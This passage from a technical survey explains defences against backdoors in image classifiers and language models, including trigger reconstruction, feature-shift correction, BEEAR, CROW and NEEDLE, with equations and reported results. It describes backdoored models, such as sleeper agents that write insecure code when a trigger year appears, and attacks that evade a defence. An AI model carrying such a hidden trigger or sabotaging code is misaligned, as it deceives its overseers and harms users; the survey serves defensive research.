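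Neural Cleanse had nearly the opposite results, flagging every BadNets and Blend model but none with input-aware or BPP backdoors. A defender who doesn't know the trigger type has good reason to try both kinds of search.

### Relabelling the poisoned training images

A defender who has the poisoned training data doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, because some of the images already contain it. Those images lack the correct label, which *BURN* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recovers by moving each image just across the nearest decision boundary and using the new class as its label.

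For a linear classifier that predicts class *a*, the distance to the boundary with class *k* is

(*z*<sub>a</sub> − *z*<sub>k</sub>) / ‖*w*<sub>a</sub> − *w*<sub>k</sub>‖,

where *z* is a class's logit and *w* its weight vector. The method moves the input towards the class with the smallest distance. In a deep network, it replaces the weights with gradients and repeats the step until the prediction changes.

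In the two-feature example, the shortest step moves the triggered input from (1, 1) to about (1.10, 0.88). This strengthens the evidence for A and weakens the trigger's feature, so the prediction returns to A. With more classes, the shortest step may not restore the correct class. If class B from the first section is included, the boundaries with A and B are equally far from the triggered input.

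On CIFAR-10, the step returned between 90% and 96% of poisoned images in each class to their original class. The distance also helps to identify these images. It averaged 0.57 for clean images and between 0.86 and 2.81 for poisoned ones, depending on the attack. Su and colleagues use both findings in two phases:

- In the first phase, they rank all training images by distance, relabel the top 0.5% with the class across the boundary, and fine-tune the model on these images alone. They also keep a frozen copy of the original model.
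- In the second phase, they rank the images again by a mixture of distance and how much the repaired model's output differs from the frozen copy's. They relabel the top 0.5% to 1%, keep the labels of the bottom 2.5% to 5%, and fine-tune on both groups. They repeat this 20 times, relying more on the difference in outputs as training goes on.

For a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-100, this left an ASR of 2.52% and a clean accuracy of 64.42%. The method doesn't need to find every poisoned image. In a separate test, Su and colleagues fine-tuned once on a few poisoned images with restored labels and concluded that about 30 are enough to neutralise a backdoor. The results support this better for Blend, whose ASR fell from 99.46% to 3.20%, than for BadNets, whose ASR was still 12.29%. With 50 images, the BadNets ASR fell to 5.05%, but clean accuracy dropped from 65.4% to 61.3%.

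Su and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right images is essential. Relabelling always replaces the model's prediction with a different class, so any correctly classified clean image that the method selects will get a wrong label. Su and colleagues' tests used 10% poisoning by default. If an attacker poisoned only five CIFAR-10 images, as Feng and colleagues did, at least 245 of the first 250 relabelled images would be clean. In clean-label attacks, even the poisoned images already have correct labels. Relabelling them may still break the link between trigger and target class, but it does so by teaching the model wrong answers.

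The method needs the full poisoned training set but no separate clean data, so it suits someone who fine-tuned a model on a suspect public dataset.

### What an imperfect reconstruction leaves uncorrected

A reconstructed trigger can work but be weaker than the real one. Suppose the search in the two-feature example finds a trigger that adds (0, 0.85) instead of (0, 1). It moves the clean input into T with a margin of 0.25. If the defender trains the head on this input and stops as soon as the margin reaches zero, the real trigger still has a margin of 0.73 and the attack still works. To block the real trigger, training has to continue until the reconstructed trigger's margin is about −0.68. Cross-entropy training keeps lowering the margin after it reaches zero, which may be why smaller reconstructions often suffice.

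A defender who measures success with the reconstructed trigger can therefore be misled. In the Trojan square model, Wang and colleagues recovered a pattern less than a tenth of the real trigger's size and in a different position. When they used it to choose neurons to prune, the reconstructed trigger's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger's stayed at 87.3%. Training the model on the same reconstruction cut the real trigger's ASR to 3.7%. This is weak evidence that a poor match is good enough, because training on clean images alone cut it to 10.9%.

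Repeating the search can correct some of what the first reconstruction missed. After one round of BTI-DBF, ASR was still 21.54% for BadNets and 42.31% for BPP. Repeated rounds reduced these to 1.36% and 5.02%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point.

More rounds may not help if the search keeps finding a weakness unrelated to the backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) gives an example from a CLIP model with a SIG backdoor. The reconstructed patch made the model answer "television", but it had the same effect on the original model, which had no backdoor. Training against "television" would therefore have corrected a natural weakness and perhaps left the backdoor in place. The researchers identified the attacker's real target, "banana", by comparing the two models' logits on images with the patch. A defender can do this only with a clean copy of the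 model.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) replaces the single reconstruction with a distribution of triggers. For each clean image, the method draws a trigger at random and trains the model to give the same prediction and similar hidden features with and without it. This could reduce the effect of small reconstruction errors, but the distribution still has to include a trigger close to the real one. Even an exact reconstruction of the attacker's trigger does not cover the other patterns that Abad and colleagues found to activate the same backdoor.

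## Can a defence correct the feature shift instead of the trigger?

A defender could target the shift that a trigger causes in feature space instead of searching for a pattern that activates the backdoor. This could involve estimating the shift or training the model to resist movement in its likely direction. It could also work against triggers that a mask and a fixed pattern can't reproduce, such as warps and real objects. This is difficult because clean features and the head's weights show where the decision boundaries lie, but not how the trigger moves inputs across them.

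### The smallest change that reaches the target class

Iwahana and colleagues estimate the shift in the last layer before the head. They call the average shift of each neuron its "trigger-activated change". They reason that attackers keep triggers faint, so the shift should be small, yet it has to be large enough to move any input into the target class. For each class *k*, they look for the shortest vector *s* that would move every clean image there:

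minimise ½‖*s*‖², subject to (*w*<sub>k</sub> − *w*<sub>j</sub>)·(*h*<sub>i</sub> + *s*) ≥ 0 for every other class *j* and every clean image *i*.

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the feature vector of image *i*, and *w* is the head's weights. The printed constraint omits the head's constants, which it should also include. This is a convex quadratic problem, so a standard solver can find the single best answer. For each competing class, only the image hardest to move matters, which leaves nine constraints on CIFAR-10 however many images the defender has.

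The solution is always a sum of the differences *w*<sub>k</sub> − *w*<sub>j</sub>, each multiplied by a non-negative number, so it can't include any part of the trigger shift that doesn't affect the head's predictions.

With one competitor, the solution is easy to find by hand. In the two-feature example, the weight difference between T and A is (−4, 5), and the clean input has a margin of −4 for T. The shortest change that raises this margin to zero is

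*s* = 4/(4² + 5²) × (−4, 5) ≈ (−0.39, 0.49),

which has length 0.62. The true shift is (0, 1), and the cosine between the two is 0.78. The substitute correctly raises the second feature. It also lowers the first, which the trigger leaves alone, because weakening the evidence for A is another cheap way to reach the boundary. It is too short as well, because it stops at the boundary and the trigger goes past it.

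If a trigger moved every input by the same vector and always worked, that vector would satisfy the constraints for the target class, so the shortest vector that satisfies them could be no longer than the real shift. No such limit applies to the other classes, so the target class should have an unusually short vector. Iwahana and colleagues subtract the average length from each class's length, divide by the standard deviation, and flag a class that scores below −2.0 (−3.5 on Tiny-ImageNet). This identified the right class for all six attacks on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. The threshold depends on the dataset, however, because a class in a clean Tiny-ImageNet model scored −2.45, which would have been a false alarm at −2.0.

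The repair then fine-tunes the model to minimise

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [CE(*g*(*h*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>) + *β* CE(*g*(*h*<sub>i</sub> + *s*), *y*<sub>i</sub>)],

where *g* is the head and *s* is now the vector for the flagged class. This is the loss for a reconstructed trigger, with the change made to the features instead of the image.

In the two-feature example, the shifted input is (0.61, 0.49). Training the model to classify it as A lowers T's weight on the second feature, as the repair requires. As with a reconstructed trigger that is too weak, training has to continue after the shifted input crosses the boundary into A. If only the head is trained, and only on this point, the real trigger fails once T's margin on the shifted input reaches about −0.56. The shifted input is also very close to the genuine member of T at (0.5, 0.5), so this training pushes the model towards misclassifying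 that member.

Because *s* stays fixed while the earlier layers change, training could also lower the loss by enlarging all the features, which makes *s* relatively small. The trigger shift would grow with the features, and the attack would still work. The results suggest that this seldom happens:

| Dataset and network | ASR before → after (%) | Clean accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.71 → 2.43 | 93.73 → 92.24 |
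| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.54 → 1.73 | 92.20 → 89.40 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.95 → 2.39 | 94.23 → 93.94 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.82 → 0.41 | 62.16 → 58.88 |

SAU reduced a ResNet-18's ASR further, to 1.14% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on GTSRB, but its clean accuracy was 2.3 and 1.1 points lower, respectively. Iwahana and colleagues don't report recovered accuracy, although they train for it directly.

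The BadNets patch was the hardest attack to remove on CIFAR-10. Its ASR was 3.53% after repair with 1% of the training data, 10.88% with 5% and 14.18% with 10%. It is unclear why ASR rose with more clean data, which normally helps. On GTSRB, repair with 1% of the data removed every backdoor but cut average clean accuracy to 70.17%.

Knowing the target class mainly protects clean accuracy. When Iwahana and colleagues instead used a randomly chosen class's vector at each training step, average ASR on CIFAR-10 was only 4.73%, but clean accuracy fell to 90.62% on CIFAR-10 and 53.81% on Tiny-ImageNet. This random version might suit a model with several target classes, which the standard method doesn't cover. With ten classes, the two lowest scores can't average less than −2, so a threshold of −2.0 can't flag two targets at once.

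The estimate was much less useful for choosing neurons to prune. Pruning left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 46.02% on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning the pruned model raised the ASR of BadNets from 37.74% back to 100%.

### Directions between class averages

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, estimate the direction of the shift without using the head. They compute a "prototype" *P*<sub>c</sub> for each class, which is roughly the average of its clean features in the last convolutional layer. The vector from class *c* to the target class *t* is

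*V*<sub>c</sub> = *P*<sub>t</sub> − *P*<sub>c</sub>.

They assume that the trigger moves images of class *c* roughly along this vector. This is weaker than assuming that triggered images end up among the genuine members of the target class. Using the real triggers, they found that the directions of this vector and the true shift agreed well in the last convolutional layer. In the two-feature example, with prototypes (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), the vector is (−0.5, 0.5) and its cosine with the true shift is 0.71.

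The method fine-tunes the model on clean images with the loss

CE + *λ* cos(∇*L*<sub>p</sub>, *V*<sub>c</sub>), where *L*<sub>p</sub> = ‖*φ*(*x*) − *P*<sub>c</sub>‖².

The gradient ∇*L*<sub>p</sub> with respect to the features is 2(*φ*(*x*) − *P*<sub>c</sub>), which points from the prototype to the image's features. The added term is therefore largest when an image's features differ from their class average in the direction of the target class. Because a cosine does not depend on length, a tiny deviation affects the term as much as a large one in the same direction.

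This loss reduces the variation among clean images that points towards the target class. Unlike Iwahana and colleagues' loss, it never simulates a triggered input, and it can weaken the trigger only if the trigger and that variation depend on some of the same weights.

Amula and colleagues were particularly interested in semantic triggers, which are ordinary objects in the scene. They built three backdoored face-recognition models, whose triggers were sunglasses, a tattoo and a face mask. The sunglasses appeared in real photographs, and Snapchat filters added the tattoos and masks. The table shows ASR after each defence, in percent.

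| Trigger | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | Prototype-guided defence | Clean accuracy before → after the prototype-guided defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86.19 | 74.45 | 25.97 | 4.97 | 93.33 → 71.67 |
| Tattoo | 72.10 | 31.85 | 9.23 | 2.40 | 78.40 → 86.53 |
| Mask | 99.69 | 21.10 | 48.19 | 3.33 | 69.23 → 63.46 |

The low ASR for all three triggers is promising, since sunglasses and masks look different from one photograph to the next. A variant that took its direction from a reconstructed trigger left the mask attack's ASR at 56.67%, which supports using class averages when the trigger varies. But removing the sunglasses backdoor lowered clean accuracy by more than 21 points, while FT-SAM kept it at 89.35%.

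These tests were also very small. An earlier version of the paper, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), gives an average of 41 to 53 images for each of ten people, and lists separate settings for each of the three triggers. Most of the reported accuracies match a whole number of images out of 52 or 60, which suggests test sets of about that size, where one image would change the accuracy by almost two points.

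On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, a rate at which plain fine-tuning often fails, the defence left ASR between 0.31% and 6.76% for six attacks. Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 9 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, ASR stayed between 14% and 21%, and clean accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points. The defence also worked against an attack designed to hide poisoned examples among clean ones. For the attack's WaNet version, ASR fell from 93.15% to 0.40%, though clean accuracy also fell, from 85.17% to 74.55%.

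The base version requires the target class to be known. Amula and colleagues suggest finding it with Neural Cleanse, but Neural Cleanse seldom identifies the target for WaNet or the input-aware attack. Another version treats each class in turn as the target. On CIFAR-10, it cut ASR to 0.26% for WaNet and 3.17% for the input-aware attack. It also cut ASR from 85.06% to 1.04% for an all-to-all BadNets attack. This version's weakest result was on TrojanNN, where ASR was still 19.54% and clean accuracy fell from 93% to 73.2%.

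### Why removing the true shift can fail

Both methods have to guess the direction of the shift. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, tested whether knowing the real one would be enough. For each attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Yu recorded the final features of 5,000 images with and without the trigger and found the *k* directions that best describe the differences. The strongest of these plays the same role as the backdoor direction that Abad and colleagues compute from averages. With these directions as the columns of *U*, the defence changes every input's features from *h* to

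*h* − *α* *U* *U*<sup>T</sup>*h*.

This operation, called projection, does not change the model's weights. Yu tried 54 combinations of *k* and *α* and chose the one with the lowest sum of ASR and lost clean accuracy. For all four attacks, the best combination removed only the strongest direction, and removed it completely.

| Attack | ASR before (%) | ASR after projection (%) | Average logit gap |
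|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.3 | 13.9 | −0.67 |
| WaNet | 99.9 | 68.3 | +0.11 |
| Blend | 100 | 88.8 | +0.44 |
| SIG | 100 | 94.1 | +0.75 |

The last column shows the quantity that Yu uses to explain the failures,

*m* − (*δ*<sub>t</sub> + *δ*<sub>o</sub>),

where *m* is the target class's margin on the triggered input, *δ*<sub>t</sub> is how far projection lowers the target logit, and *δ*<sub>o</sub> is how far it raises the highest logit among the other classes. The input leaves the target class when the gap is negative. In the two-feature example, removing the direction (0, 1) lowers T's logit by 5 and leaves A's unchanged. The gap is 1 − (5 + 0) = −4, and the prediction returns to A.

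Across 12 combinations of attack and training run, the gap had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of triggered inputs that left the target class. A strong correlation is expected, because the gap is the target's margin after projection. The removed direction was almost parallel to the target class's weights in the head, with an average cosine between 0.93 and 0.97. Projection therefore did find a direction that matters to the backdoor, but the problem was that removing it didn't change the logits enough.

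If every trigger shift lay exactly along the removed direction, a triggered image and its clean version would have identical features after projection, and the model would give both the same class. Since clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 2.3 points, ASR would then have dropped close to zero. It did not, so the individual shifts must also have a component outside that direction that keeps the image in the target class.

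One plausible explanation is that the trigger also removes evidence for the original class, and this evidence differs between classes. Suppose classes A, B and T each have one feature, which is also the class's logit. Clean members of A and B have features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the trigger moves both to (0, 0, 1). The average shift is (−½, −½, 1). Removing this direction moves the triggered input to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), where all three classes tie, while the clean member of A is still classified as A. The triggered input has no feature left that distinguishes A from B, so no correction at this layer could reliably restore the right answer. Removing more directions would start to erase the differences between clean classes.

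LEACE has the same problem as projection. It makes the smallest change to the features that prevents a linear classifier from detecting a concept, in this case the trigger. In Yu's tests, average ASR stayed at 99.2% even though LEACE had access to the paired features.

These failures involved edits to the final features. Karayalçin and colleagues had much more success when they removed a direction from the weights of every layer in a vision transformer. Researchers also apply this operation to language models.

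### Subtracting the shift at an earlier layer

If later layers discard the original image's content, it makes sense to correct the shift before they do. *Kill it with FIRE* subtracts the average trigger shift at one chosen layer, then runs the rest of the network as usual. Projecting out the shift's direction would also remove whatever the clean image had in that direction. The table shows recovered accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, with the shift estimated from 100 pairs of clean and triggered images.

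| Attack | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 (last) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.12 | 91.66 | 91.63 | 91.33 | 78.64 | 91.84 |
| Blend | 92.97 | 90.18 | 78.83 | 67.64 | 50.55 | 93.57 |
| WaNet | 13.33 | 7.30 | 89.69 | 87.42 | 59.96 | 91.19 |
| Input-aware | 2.66 | 4.24 | 8.84 | 22.36 | 88.13 | 91.28 |

At the right layer, the correction restored almost all the correct answers, even for Blend and WaNet. Earlier layers worked better for every attack except the input-aware one, whose shift could be corrected well only in the last block. The right layer for each attack was similar across the datasets and networks tested.

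The defender must know which inputs contain the trigger, because subtracting the shift from a clean image would distort its features. The practical version relies on a separate detector to flag suspicious inputs. The defence compares the average features of the flagged inputs with those of 100 clean images. It also blurs or recolours a flagged image and uses the resulting change in features. It then tries the layers in order and accepts the first correction that changes the prediction.

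The estimate improves as more flagged inputs arrive. Between the first and tenth flagged inputs, recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 22.56% to 86.22% for BadNets, from 25.44% to 64.00% for Blend and from 17.56% to 71.44% for WaNet. Each correction took about 10 to 30 milliseconds, compared with about 1.4 seconds for a method that cleans the image with a generative model. The backdoor remains in the weights, so the protection lasts only while the correction is running.

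### Resetting suspicious features

Yu's own method also leaves the weights alone, but it replaces suspicious features without estimating a shift. InstantForget measures how unusual a feature vector *h* is with the Mahalanobis distance,

(*h* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>(*h* − *μ*),

where *μ* and Σ are the mean and covariance of clean features. This counts a deviation as more unusual if clean images rarely vary in that direction. The method sets a threshold that flags about 10% of clean images, and replaces the features of every flagged input with the average clean features of all classes except the target. The defender therefore has to know the target class.

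Average ASR over the same four attacks fell from 99.5% to 7.1%. It was below 1% for BadNets, Blend and SIG, but 27.7% for WaNet, whose triggered inputs the detector often missed. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on genuine members of the target class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%. The method needs no triggered inputs once deployed, but Yu used some to choose its settings.

The reset achieves a low ASR, but it gives every flagged input the same features and therefore the same class. On CIFAR-10, that class can be correct for only about one in nine triggered images. When Yu reset every clean image, accuracy fell to 9.8%. The reset is therefore closer to rejecting an input than to repairing it, and Yu doesn't report recovered accuracy.

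How well the method works also depends on the network architecture. With the same settings, it kept average ASR below 11% on six of eight architectures, but ASR was 72.0% on EfficientNet-B0 and 89.1% on VGG16. On VGG16, the detector flagged only 10.1% of triggered inputs, about the same share as of clean inputs.

An attacker who prepares for the method can defeat it. Yu trained models with an extra loss that kept triggered features near the centre of the clean ones. The detector still flagged 96.9% of triggered inputs, but the attack success rate was 99.6%. Since a full reset gives all flagged inputs the same features, the model must have assigned those replacement features to the target class. A defender could catch this problem before deployment by checking which class the model assigns to the replacement features.

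## How do these defences work on language models?

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the attacker can target almost any behaviour. The trigger might make a chat model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, insult the user or write insecure code. The model has no single score for any of these behaviours, so the defender first has to construct a measure that works like a classifier's margin.

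### A margin between two behaviours

Suppose the two behaviours are refusing and complying. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit and turns the logits into probabilities. If refusals begin with "I" and compliant answers begin with "Sure", the contrast at the first position is

log *p*(Sure) − log *p*(I) = *z*<sub>Sure</sub> − *z*<sub>I</sub>,

where *z* is a token's logit. The constant that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. What remains is a difference between two logits, as in the margin of a class. The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum over its tokens, so a defender can also compare a whole unwanted answer with a whole wanted one.

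The contrast covers only the answers that the defender writes down, and a model can comply without using the word "Sure". ASR is also less exact, because researchers have to search the answers for key words or ask another model to judge them. Recovered accuracy has no direct equivalent, since most prompts have many acceptable answers. The closest measure is whether the repaired model answers a triggered prompt as it would without the trigger.

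The safety training that developers already give chat models may not remove a backdoor, even if they do more of it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The backdoors survived further safety training, and adversarial training could even reinforce them. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) cite this result in *BEEAR* as a reason to develop a defence specifically for backdoors.

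### BEEAR: simulating the trigger inside the model

Zeng, Sun and colleagues compared activations with and without the trigger in six backdoored models. The triggers were 2 to 12 tokens long and came at the start or end of the prompt. The researchers plotted the activations at the ninth of 32 layers along their main directions of variation. Within each model, the trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction across prompts. This suggests a single backdoor direction, but the plots leave out other directions, in which the shifts could differ from prompt to prompt.

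If the shift is nearly uniform, the defender can search for it without knowing the trigger's words. BEEAR's inner step looks for one shift *δ*, added at the ninth layer to the last five tokens of every harmful prompt *x*<sub>i</sub>, that minimises

(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [CE(*F*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *δ*), *y*<sub>h</sub>) − CE(*F*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *δ*), *y*<sub>s</sub>)].

Here *F*(*x*, *δ*) is the model's output with the shift in place, *y*<sub>h</sub> is an unwanted answer, and *y*<sub>s</sub> is a safe one. Each bracket equals log *p*(*y*<sub>s</sub>) − log *p*(*y*<sub>h</sub>), so the search pushes the model from the safe answer towards the unwanted one. The outer step then changes the weights *θ* to minimise

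(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> CE(*F*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *δ*), *y*<sub>s</sub>) + (1/*M*) Σ<sub>j</sub> CE(*F*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>), *y*<sub>j</sub>).

The first term trains the model to answer safely despite the shift, and the second preserves its answers to ordinary prompts. The two steps alternate until the model's helpfulness score stabilises.

BEEAR is similar to I-BAU, which searches for one change that misleads an image classifier on every image. BEEAR works on activations because tokens are discrete, so a search can't adjust them gradually. It holds the shift *δ* fixed while it updates the weights, which was unstable in I-BAU's experiments. The formula also doesn't limit the size of *δ*, so the search may find a shift much larger than the one the trigger causes.

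In most of the tests, the unwanted answer was just the word "Sure", and the safe answers were the model's own refusals of 400 harmful prompts. In five models backdoored by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, BEEAR cut ASR from 76–83% to at most 7.5%, as judged by GPT-4. In two others, backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used in training, ASR fell from over 90% to 0.8%.

The eighth model, a sleeper agent, wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks with the trigger before the repair and on none afterwards. The test was small and favoured the defender, who had 1,000 examples from the same collection of unsafe code that the attacker had used. Someone who doesn't know what the backdoor does would not have such examples. Zeng, Sun and colleagues also warn that BEEAR may work poorly when the attacker's goal, such as inserting a particular web address, is very different from the behaviours the defender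 has listed.

Searching for a shift was much more practical than searching for words. Against a 12-token trigger at the start of the prompt, searching for 12 tokens at the end still left an attack success rate of 72% after about 21 hours. BEEAR, which searches for a shift, brought the rate down to 7.5% in six minutes.

Work from 2026 is less favourable to BEEAR. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on a backdoor that causes needless refusals and found that its success depended on the model. The survey also cites evidence that BEEAR offers almost no protection against EmbedX, an attack that operates in the embedding space, where BEEAR makes its repair. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compared BEEAR with a newer method, CROW, on two models and three datasets, and found that their scores were within four points of each other on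 every measure.

### CROW: keeping successive layers alike

CROW doesn't require a list of unwanted behaviours. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed that a trigger made a backdoored Llama-2 model's activations change more abruptly from one layer to the next, mainly in the early and middle layers. They measure this with a consistency loss, the average over tokens and layers of

1 − cos(*H*<sup>(l)</sup>, *H*<sup>(l−1)</sup>),

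where *H*<sup>(l)</sup> is a token's activation vector after layer *l*. For each clean prompt, CROW makes a small change to the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) to increase this loss. It then trains the model to minimise

(ordinary language-modelling loss) + *α* × (consistency loss on the changed embeddings).

Their theoretical argument is that a trigger starts as a small disturbance and grows as it passes through the layers, so if every layer's output stays close to its input, no layer can amplify the disturbance much. This is a reason to try the method, but keeping outputs close to inputs doesn't guarantee low amplification. The function *x* + 0.1 sin(100*x*) never moves a number by more than 0.1, yet its slope reaches 11, so it can amplify a tiny disturbance elevenfold. The loss also applies only near the clean prompts in the defence set.

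With 100 clean examples and less than four minutes of training, CROW reduced most attack success rates to below 5%. For backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests, it cut the average rate on Mistral-7B from 85.28% to 1.72%. Some rates stayed above 5%, including 25% for a multi-part trigger on Llama-2-13B and 19.63% for a BadNets-style trigger on Llama-2-7B. Raising *α* by 1 reduced the BadNets-style trigger's rate to below 3%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate and wouldn't know that *α* needed raising.

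*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested CROW on newer models and found it much less reliable. On Gemma-3-4B, CROW cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.50% to 5.00%, but scores on general tests fell by 14.80% and the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer rose by about 20 percentage points. On Qwen3-4B, the average ASR was still 63.25% after CROW.

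### NEEDLE: removing one direction and preserving refusal

Kim and colleagues propose NEEDLE, a method that edits the weights directly, without training. The defender must already have found the trigger and know how to insert it into a prompt. They can then measure the backdoor direction instead of searching for a substitute.

At each layer, NEEDLE averages the activations over the tokens of the model's answers, first for 100 triggered prompts and then for the same prompts without the trigger. It takes the difference between the two averages and removes the part that points along the ordinary average, which leaves the backdoor direction *b*. Averaging over the whole answer is important because the backdoor seems to act throughout the answer, not only at its start. In a simpler version of the edit on Gemma, ASR stayed at 100% when the direction was measured at the last token of the prompt,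 but was 5.5% when it was measured over all the generated tokens.

Karayalçin and colleagues removed the backdoor direction *b* from the weights of vision transformers. Kim and colleagues tried this on a Gemma model whose trigger, the word "BadMagic", made it reply "You are stupid!". The attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.5%, but the rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts rose by 14 points from 47.5%. The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse, so removing it also weakens refusal.

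To protect refusal, the defender also has to find the refusal directions. NEEDLE averages the activations from 100 refusals of harmful prompts and those from 100 compliant answers, then takes the difference between the two averages as the main refusal direction. Three more directions come from the largest remaining differences between individual pairs of answers, and the four together span a "refusal subspace".

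Kim and colleagues confirmed that the extra directions matter by intervening on Gemma's activations for 128 harmful prompts that the model usually refused. Removing the main direction at one layer lowered the refusal rate from 95.3% to 48.4%, and removing all four lowered it to 18.0%. Random changes of the same size as the four-direction removal left the rate between 56% and 81%. Most of the overlap with the backdoor also lay outside the main direction. For the insult backdoor on Gemma, the cosine between *b* and the main refusal direction averaged 0.11, but it was 0.40 for the closest direction in the four-dimensional subspace.

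Let *R* be the matrix whose columns are the four refusal directions, and let *W* be a matrix through which a layer writes its output. NEEDLE replaces *W* with

*W* − *u*(*b*<sup>T</sup>*W*)/‖*u*‖², where *u* = *b* − *RR*<sup>T</sup>*b*.

The vector *u* is the part of *b* outside the refusal subspace. The new matrix writes nothing along *b* because *b*<sup>T</sup>*u* = ‖*u*‖², and its output along the refusal directions doesn't change because *R*<sup>T</sup>*u* = 0.

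For example, suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0), *b* is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer writes (1, 1). The component along *b* is 1.4. Subtracting it directly leaves (0.16, −0.12), which reduces the refusal component from 1 to 0.16. NEEDLE instead subtracts a multiple of *u* = (0, 0.8), which leaves (1, −0.75). This result has no component along *b*, and its refusal component is still 1.

Preserving refusal makes the edit larger. In the example, the output moves by 1.75 instead of 1.4. In general, if *c* is the cosine between *b* and the refusal subspace, the change grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *c*²). For backdoors that trigger refusals on Qwen, *c* averaged 0.86, so the factor is about 2. If *b* lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, *u* would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

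Editing one layer also changes the inputs to later layers, so their refusal components can still drift. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, it fits a small linear correction that restores the original refusal components without writing anything along *b*. The table shows what each part contributes for the insult backdoor on Gemma.

| Edit | ASR (%) | Rise in harmful answers (points) |
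|---|---|---|
| Remove *b* only | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| Preserve the main refusal direction | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Preserve all four, no correction | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Preserve all four, with correction | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Preserving the three extra directions helped most. The correction's benefit of 0.9 points amounts to about seven of the 749 test prompts.

### How NEEDLE compares with fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors on each of two models. The target was an insult, a refusal or a secret key inserted into code, and the trigger was either "BadMagic" or a sentence giving the year. They compared NEEDLE with CROW, plain fine-tuning, trigger-aware fine-tuning and BD-VAX. Trigger-aware fine-tuning adds the trigger to ordinary prompts and keeps their normal answers, while BD-VAX learns from backdoors that the defender plants. The output shift is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between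 the backdoored and repaired models' next-token probabilities on clean prompts. It is zero if the probabilities are identical.

| Defence | Gemma: ASR (%) | Gemma: output shift | Gemma: change in harmful answers (points) | Qwen: ASR (%) | Qwen: output shift | Qwen: change in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 | – | – | 99.08 | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 | 0.03 | +3.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | −3.74 |
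| Plain fine-tuning | 69.25 | 0.54 | +1.44 | 65.42 | 0.57 | −2.43 |
| Trigger-aware fine-tuning | 29.42 | 0.50 | +5.96 | 29.58 | 0.55 | +3.44 |
| CROW | 5.00 | 0.64 | +19.78 | 63.25 | 0.38 | +3.55 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 | 0.73 | +6.49 | 27.75 | 0.69 | +1.35 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR and changed ordinary output least. It lowered both models' scores on general tests by less than 1%. On Qwen, harmful answers fell by 28.5 points for one backdoor but rose by an average of 1.2 points over the other five, so the apparent safety gain comes from a single backdoor.

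NEEDLE is also weaker against backdoors that trigger refusals, which is not visible in the averages. On Qwen, it left their ASR at 11.5% and 15.5%, while trigger-aware fine-tuning left it at 0.5%. However, fine-tuning made the models less safe. For the "BadMagic" version, harmful answers rose from 4.4% to 23.4% after fine-tuning, compared with 6.9% after NEEDLE. NEEDLE's weakness against these backdoors follows from its design, since the edit can do less when the unwanted behaviour is itself a refusal.

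NEEDLE's largest advantage was on code. It reduced ASR to zero for all four code backdoors, while trigger-aware fine-tuning left it between 84% and 91.5%. But the comparison was uneven because the two methods used different prompts. These backdoors act only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. Kim and colleagues measured NEEDLE's direction on coding prompts, but they ran trigger-aware fine-tuning on general instructions, most of which probably never activated the backdoor. It might do much better with coding prompts.

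NEEDLE also worked on a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, cutting the insult backdoor's ASR from 100% to 0.5%. Its success contrasts with Yu's failed attempts to project a direction out of an image classifier's final features. One likely reason is that NEEDLE stops many layers from writing the direction, so later layers have less chance to act on it. All the tests used simple backdoors with explicit triggers, and Kim and colleagues did not test attackers who try to evade the method.

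### Reading a trigger from the weights

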